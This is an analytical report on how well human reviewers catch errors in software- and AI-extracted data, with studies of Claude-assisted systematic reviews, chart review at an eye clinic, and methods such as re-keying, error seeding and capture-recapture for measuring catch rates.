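More accurate software leaves more errors after review only if the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. Suppose an upgrade cuts the share of wrong fields from 5% to 1%, and reviewers' catch rate falls from 90% to 30%. In 10,000 fields, the old software made 500 errors, and reviewers missed 50. The new software makes 100, and reviewers miss 70. The miss rate grew sevenfold, from 10% to 70%, while the error rate shrank fivefold.

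If reviewers caught only 60% of the errors before the upgrade, 200 remained. The new software makes only 100 errors in total, so fewer would remain even if reviewers stopped checking.

Better software can leave more errors after review only if the share of errors it eliminates is smaller than the share reviewers used to catch. The table shows how far the catch rate would have to fall for that to happen.

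| Old catch rate | Software makes a quarter fewer errors | Software makes half as many errors | Software makes a fifth as many errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Below 87% | Below 80% | Below 50% |
| 80% | Below 73% | Below 60% | Impossible |
| 60% | Below 47% | Below 20% | Impossible |
| 50% | Below 33% | Impossible | Impossible |

In the census, death-certificate and emissions studies, where people judged a value already in front of them, they caught from about a third to about 70% of errors overall. At those rates, an upgrade that removes more than 70% of the errors is safe by this measure, but a small upgrade is not. In a queue where people check very well, only a near-perfect upgrade is safe, because they have the most vigilance to lose.

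In the classic result on rare targets, the miss rate rose far too little to offset the targets' rarity. When targets fell from 50% of the pictures to 1%, they became 50 times rarer but the miss rate rose only fourfold, so the total number of missed targets fell by more than 90%. Players of the baggage game came closer to the break-even point. They missed 73% of the rarest items and 8% of the common ones, a ninefold difference. If the rare items had appeared 0.15% of the time and the common ones 1%, players would have missed about 11 rare items and 8 common ones in 10,000 appearances. The true frequencies were further apart, possibly far enough that players missed fewer rare items than common ones.

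Counting the correct values that reviewers wrongly change usually strengthens the case for better software. Suppose the reviewers in the 90% example spoiled 1% of correct values when errors were common and 0.2% once errors were rare, as expected with a higher threshold. Then 145 of the 10,000 fields would be wrong after review with the old software and about 90 with the new, even though the reviewers' catch rate fell to 30%.

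The condition compares rates, but an organisation that processes more documents can end up with more errors even if its error rate falls. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of a review agency whose applications triple while better screening halves its error rate, so the number of harmful approvals rises by half.

The condition also leaves out the time spent checking, which rises for each error caught as errors become rarer, even if reviewers stay just as vigilant. People in the emissions experiment spent 55 seconds per figure, and at that rate checking 10,000 fields takes about 153 hours. If 5% of the fields are wrong and the reviewer catches half of the errors, each correction takes about 37 minutes. If 0.1% are wrong and she still catches half, she makes five corrections, at about 31 hours each. Nobody would spend that long correcting a shipping method, but for a supplier's bank account,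 31 hours of a clerk's time may still cost less than a payment sent to the wrong account.

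## Professionals checking AI extractions in medicine and research

Whether checking is worth the time depends partly on who does it, and the most encouraging results come from medical research. A systematic review collects the studies on a question, such as whether counselling prevents heart disease, and combines their findings. To write one, researchers copy figures from each study's article into a table, a step they also call data extraction. *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis* (Macnamara, 2026) cites a sample in which this took from under an hour to more than six and a half hours per article. Research groups have therefore begun to let large language models fill in the table and have a person check it. Several groups have compared the results with those of people working without AI.

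### Six reviews extracted twice

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) reports the most careful of these comparisons, which ran inside six ongoing systematic reviews on subjects from hospital infections to tobacco use among children. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality and RTI International, a research institute, paid for the work.

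Two teams extracted data from the same 63 studies. On one team, a researcher filled in the table and a colleague checked it. On the other, Anthropic's language model Claude filled in the table and a person checked it. The trial began with Claude 2.1 and ended with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer versions have since replaced.

In both teams, the person checking could see the extracted values, so both did dependent verification. The trial therefore compares software with a person only as the first extractor.

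*Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, 2024) describes how the researchers identified errors. An adjudicator who did not know which team had produced which table compared the two entries for each item. If the entries differed in substance, the adjudicator checked the article, decided which team had made a mistake and rated how serious it was. A second adjudicator reviewed every disagreement, and a third settled any differences between the first two. The researchers used the corrected human table as the reference standard, which the preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, calls "enhanced human data extraction".

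Hiding the source of an extraction matters because an adjudicator who distrusts AI might judge a colleague's extraction more leniently. A model's phrasing can reveal the source, so the protocol for a similar trial, *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), has the checker delete remarks such as a note that the mean age was missing and the median was used instead.

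The breakdown by error type and the times come from a later version of the talk, Gartlehner (2025), in *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*.

| Share of 9,341 data items | Claude, then a human checker | A person, then a human checker |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Data in the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
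| Wrong calculation | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Median minutes per study | 84 | 125 |

A major error is one that could lead to a wrong conclusion if nobody corrected it. The two teams made about the same number of these, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. Overall, the team with Claude made about 190 fewer errors, or three per study.

The accuracy gap of two percentage points is less certain than it looks. The confidence intervals are about as narrow as they would be if all 9,341 items were independent, but the items come from 63 articles, and someone who misunderstands one article can get a dozen items wrong. The teams also consisted of different people, and Gartlehner lists variation between people among the weaknesses of such trials. It is safer to conclude that Claude with a checker did about as well as two people and took less time.

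Extraction was faster with Claude in five of the six reviews, by between 26 and 78 minutes per study. In the sixth, on nerve blocks for pain after heart and lung surgery, the median time was 85 minutes with Claude and 60 without. Gartlehner and colleagues say they found it hard to track time consistently.

The two teams agreed on 77.2% of items. The adjudicators went back to the article when the teams disagreed, so a mistake that both teams made would usually have counted as correct, and both accuracy figures are probably a little too high. The two error rates add up to 20.0% of items, but the teams disagreed on 22.8%, so on at least 2.8% of items they disagreed without either being wrong. Gartlehner gives the example of one team taking the results for every patient assigned to a treatment and the other only for those who followed the plan.

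### Why most errors were gaps

Missed data made up about six in ten errors on each team. The team with Claude missed less data, but it did not let through fewer wrong values: the three kinds in the table add up to 3.3% for both teams.

An empty cell is harder to check than a filled one because the checker has no value to compare with the article. The cell may well be right, since many articles don't report everything a review asks for, but to find out she has to search the whole article, including its footnotes and appendices. The fieldworkers with incomplete address lists had the same problem.

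Under Gartlehner's sample instructions, the model should record "not reported" if it can't find an item. This is sensible because it discourages the model from inventing a value, but a figure that the model overlooked then appears as a completed entry. If the print shop's software wrote "none" in the discount field whenever it found no discount, the reviewer would have a value to tick even when the software had missed a discount.

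Gartlehner and colleagues also report a positive predictive value of 99.2% for the team with Claude, apparently counting as false only the values entered where the article gave none. The share of filled cells that were right was lower, at most 96.7%, because wrong values made up 3.3% of all items.

### People checking people

The team without AI still got 11% of items wrong after a second person had checked the first person's work. Earlier studies of human extraction found more errors. Gartlehner gives ranges from four papers, including a 2006 study by Buscemi and colleagues and a 2019 trial by Li and colleagues.

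| Method | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| One person extracts | 34% to 36% |
| One person extracts, another verifies | 16% to 24% |
| Two people extract independently | 14% to 16% |

These ranges imply that a verifier removes about 30% to 55% of the first person's errors, which is close to the half Statistics Sweden assumed. The estimate is rough because the figures come from different groups, who extracted different articles and may have defined errors differently.

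Extracting twice looks only slightly better than verifying. Li and colleagues compared the two in their trial of the Data Abstraction Assistant, a program that helps people extract data, and the ranges in the table meet at 16%. At the transplant registry, by contrast, double entry caught far more errors than reading aloud. The results probably differ because two people make more of the same errors when the work takes judgement, as extracting from a medical article does. Cochrane, an international network that publishes systematic reviews, still requires two independent extractors for data on outcomes. Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, tested whether AI could replace one of the two extractors.

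Error rates in this field also depend heavily on whether they count studies or individual values. Gartlehner reports that up to 50% of studies in systematic reviews had at least one extraction error. *EviSearch* (2026), a paper on AI extraction from clinical trials, cites the same source for "extraction error rates of up to 50%", which sounds as if half of the values were wrong. The studies in Gartlehner and colleagues' trial had an average of 148 items each. If only 1% of items were wrong, at random, 77% of studies that size would contain at least one error. *Effects of Low-Carbohydrate and Ketogenic Diets on Anaerobic Performance in Competitive Athletes*, a 2026 review whose researchers used AI for their first drafts, reports that the AI's drafts differed from the human extraction in 3 of 15 studies (20%) but in only about 0.9% of fields.

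### Patient charts at an eye clinic

Gartlehner and colleagues evaluated the finished tables. A group at Columbia University evaluated the AI's output before and after a person checked it, which allows an estimate of the check's effect.

*OphthoACR (Ophthalmology Automated Chart Review)* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o to read patients' records. The researchers tested it on 5,834 documents, some handwritten, from 91 patients who had received a replacement lens in the eye. The tool extracted 16 variables per patient, including the lens model, the pressure in the eye three months after surgery, and complications such as swelling of the retina. It also gave the passage each value came from. Three clinical reviewers decided the correct values by consensus.

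A clinician reviewing charts by hand got 82.28% of the values right and took 25.2 minutes per chart. The AI alone got 94.25% right in 80 seconds. A clinician who checked the AI's values against the chart got 97.07% right in 8.8 minutes.

| | AI alone | AI, then a clinician | Share of the AI's errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details of the surgery | 96.48% | 98.90% | 69% |
| Eye measurements after three months | 93.41% | 96.71% | 50% |
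| Complications | 92.62% | 95.60% | 40% |
| All variables | 94.25% | 97.07% | 49% |

The last column is calculated from the other two and, like the Swedish census figures, shows net reductions. The check removed half of the errors overall. It removed the smallest share of errors for complications, which call for the most judgement, as industry codes did in the census. However, the difference between 69% and 40% is based on only a few dozen errors.

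The AI and the clinician who worked by hand tended to make different mistakes. People missed complications when a patient had made many visits, or when the notes mentioned only a "trace" of inflammation. The AI's errors included recording the date of an operation that the clinic had scheduled but never performed. Where the AI and the first human review disagreed about a complication, the AI was right 78% of the time. Using both can therefore catch errors that either alone would miss.

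The comparison between 97% and 82% overstates the advantage of the assisted method. The clinician who worked by hand had no colleague to check the results, so the study compares a single manual pass with an AI pass followed by a human check. The people who built the tool also tested it. They had trained it on the clinic's surgical notes from 2018 to 2023, and the test patients had their operations between 2020 and 2024, so some of their notes may have been in the training material. That could have raised the AI's own accuracy and left the clinician fewer errors to find.

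### Where the time goes

Kasireddy, Chow and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Data Extraction Automation*, report larger time savings for reviews of cancer treatments. They refined the AI's extraction on seven articles and tested it on 20 others. Claude alone took an average of 4.5 minutes per article, Claude with a human checker took 64.5 minutes, and traditional human extraction took about 240 minutes. Of the values Claude extracted, 98.2% matched the human extractions, and it found 96.6% of the values it should have found. These accuracy figures are for Claude alone, and the abstract gives none for Claude with a checker.

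The AI extracted 117,889 values. If they all came from the 20 test articles, each article averaged nearly 5,900, and a checker with an hour per article would have had to verify almost 100 a minute. Many are presumably repeats, such as a study's name on every row, because even people extracting by hand would have had to enter about 25 a minute. Still, anyone checking at close to that speed is probably only spot-checking. Participants in the emissions experiment spent an average of 55 seconds on one figure, and the eye clinic's clinician spent about 33.

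Smaller studies also found that checking AI output was quicker than extracting by hand. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, extracting data from a study with the AI took less than 14 minutes including human review, 22 minutes less than extraction by people. The AI took 26.6 seconds of that. *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* describes two participants who each extracted data from five studies by hand and corrected the AI's extractions from five others. They did better with the AI, but two people are too few to show much.

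In all of these workflows, the AI takes seconds or a few minutes, and the human check takes nearly all of the remaining time. A faster model can save almost no more time, so an organisation that wants to save more has to shorten the check or check fewer values.

### What served as the right answer

Some newer studies use weaker reference standards than Gartlehner and colleagues did. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues (2026), who work mainly for the drug company Astellas and the research firm PPD Evidera, had an AI tool repeat the extraction for a review of what pancreatic cancer costs. One person compared its output with the table that people had already completed. On average, 72.93% of the AI's values were correct and 13.35% were incorrect. Most of the rest were missing or incomplete.

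When an AI is checked against a finished human table, every human mistake counts against the AI. In an earlier test, Gartlehner's group compared Claude's output for ten drug trials with 160 values that people had extracted, and found 21 minor errors in the human data. In one case, the share of women in a group was 39.6% in one version and 60.4% in the other. These add up to 100%, so one was presumably the share of men.

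Even so, the result shows how much the accuracy of reviewed data depends on the extraction tool. If a checker caught half of the errors in an extraction that was 73% accurate, more than 13% of the values would still be wrong. That is worse than the 11% left by the two-person team in Gartlehner and colleagues' trial, though the reviews differ too much for an exact comparison.

The opposite problem arises when people create the reference standard by confirming the AI's answers. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), two experts reviewed a sample of the AI answers that were to serve as the standard. They confirmed 35 of the 40 answers in which the AI had least confidence, and all 24 others picked at random. The paper estimates from this that the standard is about as accurate as one that two people produce independently by hand.

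The 24 random answers are too few to support that. If 12% of all the answers were wrong, a sample that size would still contain no errors about one time in twenty. The experts also seem to have judged the AI's answers rather than producing their own, so those answers may have influenced them, as the existing codes influenced the death-certificate coders.

The 2026 trial protocol described above uses the stronger two-team design with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers plan to extract data from 100 trials involving children in Canada, with a human checker on each team. They will look up the article only when the teams disagree on an item, so they too will miss errors that both teams make. As of June 2026, they had no results.

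### Good results and missed errors

These results are compatible with the evidence that reviewers miss between a third and two-thirds of errors. Gartlehner and colleagues asked whether AI with a checker produces a better table than people do. It can do so even if the checker catches few errors, as long as the software makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces.

At the eye clinic, accuracy rose from 82.28% by hand to 97.07% with the AI and a clinician. The AI alone accounted for 12 of the nearly 15 percentage points gained, so the assisted method would still have been much more accurate than the manual one if the clinician had approved every value without reading it.

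After the check, 9.0% of the items from Claude's team were wrong in the six reviews. That rate could have resulted from checkers catching many errors or few. The table shows what they would have had to catch for different starting error rates in Claude's items, assuming they made no correct items wrong.

| Claude's items wrong before the check | Errors the checkers caught |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
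| 18% | 50% |
| 30% | 70% |

In the earlier test on ten drug trials, Claude got 6 of 160 values wrong, or just under 4%. If it did as well in the six reviews, the checkers must have made the tables less accurate. More likely, the reviews were harder to extract from, since the ten trials were a convenience sample of well-written articles. Gartlehner's results therefore don't show whether the checkers were vigilant or the software was accurate.

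Planted errors would show which, as they did in the test with AI ratings of teaching videos. Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and had doctors review them.

Macnamara proposes an experiment to test whether AI biases the people who extract data for reviews. It would randomly assign skilled researchers to work without AI or with an AI acting as an assistant, an independent second coder or a judge. If AI biased them, the groups that used it would make more errors than the group that didn't. She expects researchers to defer less to an AI assistant than to an AI in either of the other roles.

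Professionals may also confirm an AI's errors. Macnamara cites evidence that people with more expertise rely less on decision aids, which may partly explain why the clinician at Columbia improved on the AI. But she also cites a study in which people who felt more responsible for the outcome relied more on an algorithm, so telling reviewers that they are accountable for the table may not make them read the article.

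For an organisation that already has good software, the value added by the check matters more than the comparison with manual work. At the eye clinic, the clinician spent about 13 hours on the 91 charts and removed roughly 40 errors, or one every 20 minutes.

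## How to measure the share of errors reviewers catch

The Columbia study can be used to estimate how many errors the check removed because three clinical reviewers had decided the correct value of every variable. A working review queue records only what reviewers changed and how long they took, so a manager who wants to know the catch rate first has to determine the correct values for some of the entries.

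### What the log shows

The edit rate lumps together the wrong values that reviewers catch and the right values that they change by mistake. If *e* is the share of fields wrong on arrival, *c* the catch rate and *o* the overcorrection rate, the edit rate is

*ec* + (1 − *e*)*o*

Nobody can work back from this to *c* without also knowing *e* and *o*. All four queues below have an edit rate of 1%.

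| Fields wrong on arrival | Wrong fields caught | Right fields spoiled | Errors left in 10,000 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | All | None | 0 |
| 2% | Half | None | 100 |
| 5% | One in five | None | 400 |
| 0.5% | Half | 0.75% | 100 |

Checking every edited field against the source page would separate real corrections from edits that made a correct value wrong. It would not find the errors that reviewers confirmed, because nobody edited those fields.

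Teams that inspect software designs for defects have the same difficulty. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, describe teams that compare the number of defects found with the historical average and inspect again if the number looks unusual. A good document may get a second inspection it doesn't need, while a bad one that the inspectors skimmed may not get one. If a team instead sets a minimum number of defects, inspectors may look for only enough to meet it. A minimum edit rate would tempt reviewers in the same way, and they could meet it by tidying date formats.

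Time per field can show that a reviewer skipped the check. A reviewer who confirms 27 fields in five seconds has not compared them with the page. Above some minimum, time is a poor guide to accuracy. The two had almost no correlation in the emissions experiment. Time may also partly duplicate the edit rate, since changing a value takes longer than accepting it. In the tax experiment, people who changed a figure that was too high and still overpaid took about twice as long as those who left it unchanged.

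### Keying a sample again without the software's values

In blind re-keying, someone enters a sample of fields from the page without seeing what the software or the reviewer entered. The print shop could do this in five steps.

1. Store the software's value and the reviewer's final value for every field.
2. Draw a random sample from everything that has passed review, including the fields nobody changed.
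3. Give a clerk who has not seen those invoices the page and an empty field.
4. Have a computer compare her entry with both stored values, and count the field as right if all three match.
5. Send the remaining fields to another person, who decides the right value from the page without knowing who or what produced each entry.

The catch rate is the share of the software's errors that reviewers corrected. If the software got 100 fields in the sample wrong and reviewers corrected 46 of them, the catch rate is 46%. Unlike the log, the sample also shows how often reviewers changed right values to wrong ones and how often they replaced one wrong value with another.

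Re-keying misses any error that the clerk repeats. Zheng examines this weakness in *Probability of Undetectable Error in Independent Dual Programming Validation for Analysis Results*, which concerns clinical trials, where two programmers often write the same analysis separately and compare the results. Zheng treats each programmer's mistakes as random events and counts an error as undetectable when both go wrong at the same step. For a given total number of mistakes, undetectable errors are most common when the two programmers err equally often. If one clerk gets 1% of fields wrong and another 5%, both should be wrong on about 5 fields in 10,000, compared with about 9 if each gets 3% wrong.

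Zheng concludes that programmers with similar styles, ability and knowledge are more likely to leave undetectable errors. The model doesn't quite establish this, because it assumes that the two programmers' mistakes are unrelated. But Zheng also reports that in practice most undetectable errors come from the algorithm and the conventions for handling data, which both programmers take from the same documents. Zheng advises the second programmer to interpret those documents independently. The print shop's clerk should likewise read the definition of "total" for herself instead of asking the reviewer.

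Errors that the software and the clerk share can inflate the measured catch rate, because the shop doesn't count them and reviewers probably miss them too. Suppose the software makes 100 errors in the sample and the clerk repeats ten of them. If reviewers catch 45 of the other 90 and none of those ten, the shop will calculate a catch rate of 50% when the true rate is 45%.

Fields that need judgement may have no stable right answer, since even Statistics Sweden's expert coders changed some of their own codes on a second pass.

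### How many errors the sample needs

What limits the precision of a catch rate is the number of errors in the sample, not the number of fields. To place a catch rate *c* within a margin *m* at 95% confidence, the sample needs roughly

1.96² × *c*(1 − *c*) / *m*²

errors. For a catch rate near 50% and a margin of 10 percentage points, that is 96. A margin of five points takes 384. Most fields are right, so finding that many errors means keying many more fields.

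| Fields wrong on arrival | Fields to re-key for 96 errors | Fields to re-key for 384 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,920 | 7,680 |
| 1% | 9,600 | 38,400 |
| 0.1% | 96,000 | 384,000 |

If keying a field takes ten seconds, 9,600 fields take about 27 hours. That much work is practical once or twice a year for a large queue, but not for a small one. Still, an organisation that doesn't measure may be paying for checks without knowing what share of errors they catch. Lyberg reports that verification in the 1965 Swedish census cost more than 20% of the original coding cost.

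Using the log of reviewers' changes can roughly halve the number of fields a clerk has to key. Suppose reviewers changed 500 of 100,000 fields, and someone checks all 500 and finds they were real corrections. Only the number of missed errors is then uncertain. If a clerk keys 4,800 of the unchanged fields and finds 24 errors, about 500 errors probably remain in the whole batch. The catch rate is again about 50%, give or take ten points.

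These figures assume that the errors are unrelated. Extraction software repeats its mistakes, so if 60 of the 96 errors come from one supplier's layout, the sample mostly shows how reviewers handle that supplier's documents. The shop should draw from many suppliers and assume the true margin is wider. The 96 errors also measure only the queue as a whole, and measuring each of ten reviewers as precisely would take 96 errors per reviewer.

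### Planting errors on purpose

With seeding, the organisation doesn't have to search for errors. It takes fields whose correct values it already knows, makes some of them wrong, and sees which of those reviewers change. Preparing 96 seeded errors takes far less work than keying 9,600 fields, and the reviewers would be checking the queue anyway.

Lyberg describes a forerunner called a master set, a collection of items whose correct categories the office knows in advance. Supervisors could use one to train coders, decide who was ready for real work, and later check whether a coder was getting worse. Finding the items was difficult. The most practical choice was to take them from an earlier survey, but such a set could not be used to control the current coding. Statistics Sweden built a master set for the 1970 census, found that it worked best for teaching, and used it for two weeks before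 coders started production.

Airports test screeners during live work by occasionally projecting the recorded image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray picture of a passenger's bag, a technique called threat image projection. If the screener presses the button for a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether it had planted one. It then removes the planted image, and the screener examines the bag again. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The systems there planted an image in 2.9% of bags.

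At the print shop, a supervisor would copy an invoice whose values a clerk has already keyed and checked, move the net amount into the total field, and record the change. The small image beside the field would have to show the net amount too, or the mismatch would reveal the test. The invoice would then join the ordinary queue. Afterwards, the supervisor would record what the reviewer did and restore the right value, which needs care because a reviewer's validation in UiPath can't be reverted. The shop would have to block seeded invoices from its payment run, whether or not the reviewer caught the error.

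Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted by American Banker, advises banks to do something similar with AI output and to share the anonymized results with the whole team. He also suggests asking reviewers how confident they are before and after they check. He sees a complacency problem if they are very confident and often wrong.

Ranking individual reviewers takes more seeds than measuring the overall catch rate. Buser and colleagues calculated how many planted images each screener must see for the scores to reach a given reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that is not due to chance. On average, a reliability of 0.7 took 125 images, 0.8 took 214, and 0.9 took 481. They recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining. *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005)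 also recommends aggregating the data so that the sample is large enough for statistical analysis. At a seeding rate of 1%, a reviewer would have to check about 800 invoices of 27 fields each to see 214 seeds. A small shop that can't reach that number for each reviewer can still calculate a catch rate for the whole queue.

### How realistic the planted errors must be

Seeding can also be used to estimate how many real errors remain. Mills proposed this for software testing in 1972, according to Briand and colleagues. If testers find 60 of 100 planted defects, they have presumably found about 60% of the real ones too. This works only if planted and real defects are equally easy to find, but Briand and colleagues cite a later objection that planted ones are much easier.

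The resulting estimate can be far off. Suppose a queue contains 150 real errors and reviewers catch 60 of them (40%), but they catch 80 of 100 seeded errors because those are cruder. The shop would divide 60 by 0.8, conclude that there were 75 real errors, and expect 15 to remain, when 90 actually would.

Airport planting has a milder version of this problem. Buser and colleagues compared the planted images with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the same screeners. Screeners found 79% of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for planted images. But the odds of finding a smuggled item rose by nearly half for each standard deviation in a screener's planted-image score. Planted errors can therefore show who checks better, or whether checking is getting worse, even if they overstate how many real errors people catch.

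Planting errors where they are easy to spot distorts the measured catch rate more than planting errors that look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on images from a large European airport. In about one in six planted images, the item was badly aligned with its surroundings, for example a bomb lying at an angle when the laptop, watch and belt were all square with the tray. This made the item easier to spot, but the researchers estimate that removing every such flaw would have raised the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Leaving out the images with simple, uncluttered baggage lowered the detection rate by about ten percentage points.

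For invoices, an easily seen error is the equivalent of an uncluttered bag. If a shop plants only altered digits, and its reviewers resemble the people in the emissions experiment, it will measure a catch rate of about 82%. If half of the software's real errors are altered digits and half break a rule, the true rate will be about 57%. The shop can avoid this overestimate by first re-keying a modest sample of invoices, planting the kinds of error it finds there, and weighting the catch rate for each kind by how often the software makes it.

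Reviewers may also learn to recognise the seeds. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners' average detection rate for planted images rose over the four years. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the rise came from better threat detection and how much from familiarity with the images, even though the airport replaced at least a tenth of its collection each year. As scores bunched near the top, the images also became less useful for distinguishing between screeners. The researchers advise replacing more of the easy images once the average nears 90%. If a print shop reuses the same wrong total on the same wholesaler's invoice, its reviewers will learn to recognise it much sooner.

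Planting errors also makes errors more common, and the research on rare targets suggests that reviewers will then catch a larger share of them. If the software gets 0.1% of fields wrong and the shop plants errors in another 1%, reviewers see errors eleven times as often as before. Airports plant images partly to raise the catch rate in this way. The measured rate is therefore a fair estimate only while the planting continues, and the catch rate would probably fall if the shop stopped. Immediate feedback can also mislead reviewers, since, as Buser and colleagues note, a screener may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it planted nothing.

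### Estimating the total from two reviewers

An organisation that already sends some documents to two reviewers can estimate the number of errors without re-keying documents or planting errors in them. Suppose reviewers A and B check the same batch separately. After someone confirms that their changes were real corrections, A has caught 30 errors and B has caught 24, with 18 caught by both.

A found 18 of the 24 errors that B found, or 75%. If A caught the same share of all the errors in the batch, the 30 that A found are 75% of the total, so there are 40. Together the reviewers found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36, which leaves four that neither found. By the same reasoning, B's catch rate is 18 out of 30, or 60%.

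Polya (1976), in *Probabilities in Proofreading*, gave the general form. If two proofreaders find *A* and *B* misprints and *C* of these are the same, the estimated total is *AB*/*C*, and the estimated number both missed is (*A* − *C*)(*B* − *C*)/*C*. Biologists use the same arithmetic to estimate animal populations, by marking the animals they catch and counting the marked ones in a second catch. Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* notes that demographers had the formula by 1949, and that the estimate is undefined if the proofreaders find no misprints in common.

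The measured rate is imprecise when there are few errors. A's 75% is based on only 24 errors, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%.

More seriously, the formula holds only if A's chance of catching an error doesn't depend on whether B caught it. Polya calls this independence "an essential assumption". It fails whenever some errors are harder to catch than others, even if the reviewers never speak to each other. Suppose a batch contains 50 easy errors, which each reviewer catches 90% of the time, and 50 hard ones, which each catches 10% of the time. Each reviewer finds about 50 errors, including about 41 that the other also finds. The formula gives a total of 61 errors and a catch rate of 82%, but the batch contains 100 errors and each reviewer catches about 50%. The formula also gives two as the number of errors both reviewers missed, when they missed about 41.

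In *The hazards of optimal proofreading*, Tierney (1983) warned that assuming all misprints are equally easy to spot can be extremely misleading. He calculated that, with four readings, this assumption underestimates the expected number of remaining errors by a factor of at least 2.5, and by a factor of 22 in one case he considered plausible. Distributed Proofreaders, a volunteer project that corrects digitised books, gives the same warning about Polya's formula in its *Confidence in Page Algorithm*.

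In a review queue, both reviewers also see the same pre-filled value, so they can miss the same errors. Suppose the batch that gave 30, 24 and 18 really contained 60 errors. In 20 of them, the software had put the net amount in the total field, and both reviewers accepted it because the number was on the page and looked right. Those 20 errors appear on neither list. The formula still gives 40 errors, so A seems to have caught 75% instead of 50%, and four errors seem to remain instead of 24. Uneven difficulty also makes the estimated catch rate too high. The estimate can be too low if the reviewers specialise, say one in tax and the other in bank details, because their lists then overlap too little. In most queues, though, the result is best read as the highest likely catch rate.

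Tests on documents with known defects support the same conclusion. Briand and colleagues used inspections of software requirements by professionals at NASA, including a 17-page specification for a cash machine with 29 defects. The estimates of total defects were usually too low, and no formula was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, the best formulas allowed for some defects being harder to find than others and had a median error between 5% and 16%. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also report underestimates and propose a correction based on experience. Few invoice teams can assign four reviewers to the same document. With only two, it makes more sense for one to start from an empty field, since the pre-filled value can then influence only the other.

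## Review designs intended to make people read the source

The print shop could leave a few important fields empty in routine work, as well as for measurement, so that the clerk has to read the page to fill them in. Other designs keep the software's value but change when or how the reviewer sees it. The screen may hide the value until she has entered her own, show where it appears on the page, or mark it as doubtful. Researchers have tested several of these designs, but rarely on fields that software had extracted from documents.

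### Keying the most important fields blind

Suppose the print shop needs 12 fields from each invoice, and a mistake in the total, the bank account or the due date could be expensive. The clerk types these three from the invoice without seeing the software's values, and a computer compares her entries with the software's. The other nine fields arrive pre-filled, and she checks them by eye as before.

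Suppose a clerk keys each field without seeing the software's value, and the two entries are then compared. If the clerk and the software each get 1% of fields wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated, their entries differ on about 2% of fields. Both are wrong on 0.01% of fields, and those errors go unnoticed only when the two wrong values match, so at most 0.01% of fields have unnoticed errors. If the clerk instead checks the software's values by eye and catches half of its errors, 0.5% of fields remain wrong, 50 times that maximum.

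| Errors left in 10,000 invoices | Three important fields | Other nine fields |
|---|---|---|
| Check all 12 by eye | 150 | 450 |
| Key three blind, check nine by eye | 3 at most, before mistakes in resolving mismatches | 450 |

Blind keying removes only about a quarter of the errors that would otherwise remain, but these are in the fields where errors cost the most. Keying three fields at ten seconds each adds 30 seconds to each invoice, minus the time the clerk no longer spends checking those fields by eye.

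Somebody also has to resolve about 600 mismatches. If that person picks the wrong value 5% of the time, 30 errors get through, ten times as many as get through because the software and the clerk made the same mistake. The shop should take more care over resolving mismatches than over keying.

Some commercial software already supports this kind of check. Snap Surveys' *Verifying data entry*, part of the manual for a program used to enter paper questionnaires, recommends that a second person key the data again, because operators often repeat their own mistakes. When the two entries differ, the program stops and shows both, and the second person enters the right one. Showing the first value brings back its influence, although the second person knows that one of the two is wrong. A supervisor can apply the check to every questionnaire or to a sample, such as one chosen at random from each group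 of ten.

The print shop could probably build a similar check in UiPath by withholding the three values from its review screen. The double-entry experiments suggest this would work, but nobody seems to have published a trial comparing blind keying with ordinary review on fields extracted by AI.

### When the document itself is ambiguous

The 0.01% figure assumes that the software's mistakes and the clerk's are unrelated, but ambiguous documents make both more likely to err. Suppose 2% of invoices print the net amount in bold on the first page and the amount due in small type on the second. On these, the software and the clerk each enter the net amount as the total 40% of the time. On all other invoices, each gets the total wrong about 0.2% of the time, so each still has an overall error rate of 1%.

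Both now enter the same wrong total on 0.32% of all invoices (2% × 40% × 40%). That is 32 unnoticed wrong totals in 10,000 invoices, instead of one. The mismatch rate falls from about 2% to less than 1.4%, so a manager who watched only mismatches would think the data had improved. Checking by eye might not do better, because a reviewer who sees the bold figure already in the field will probably confirm it.

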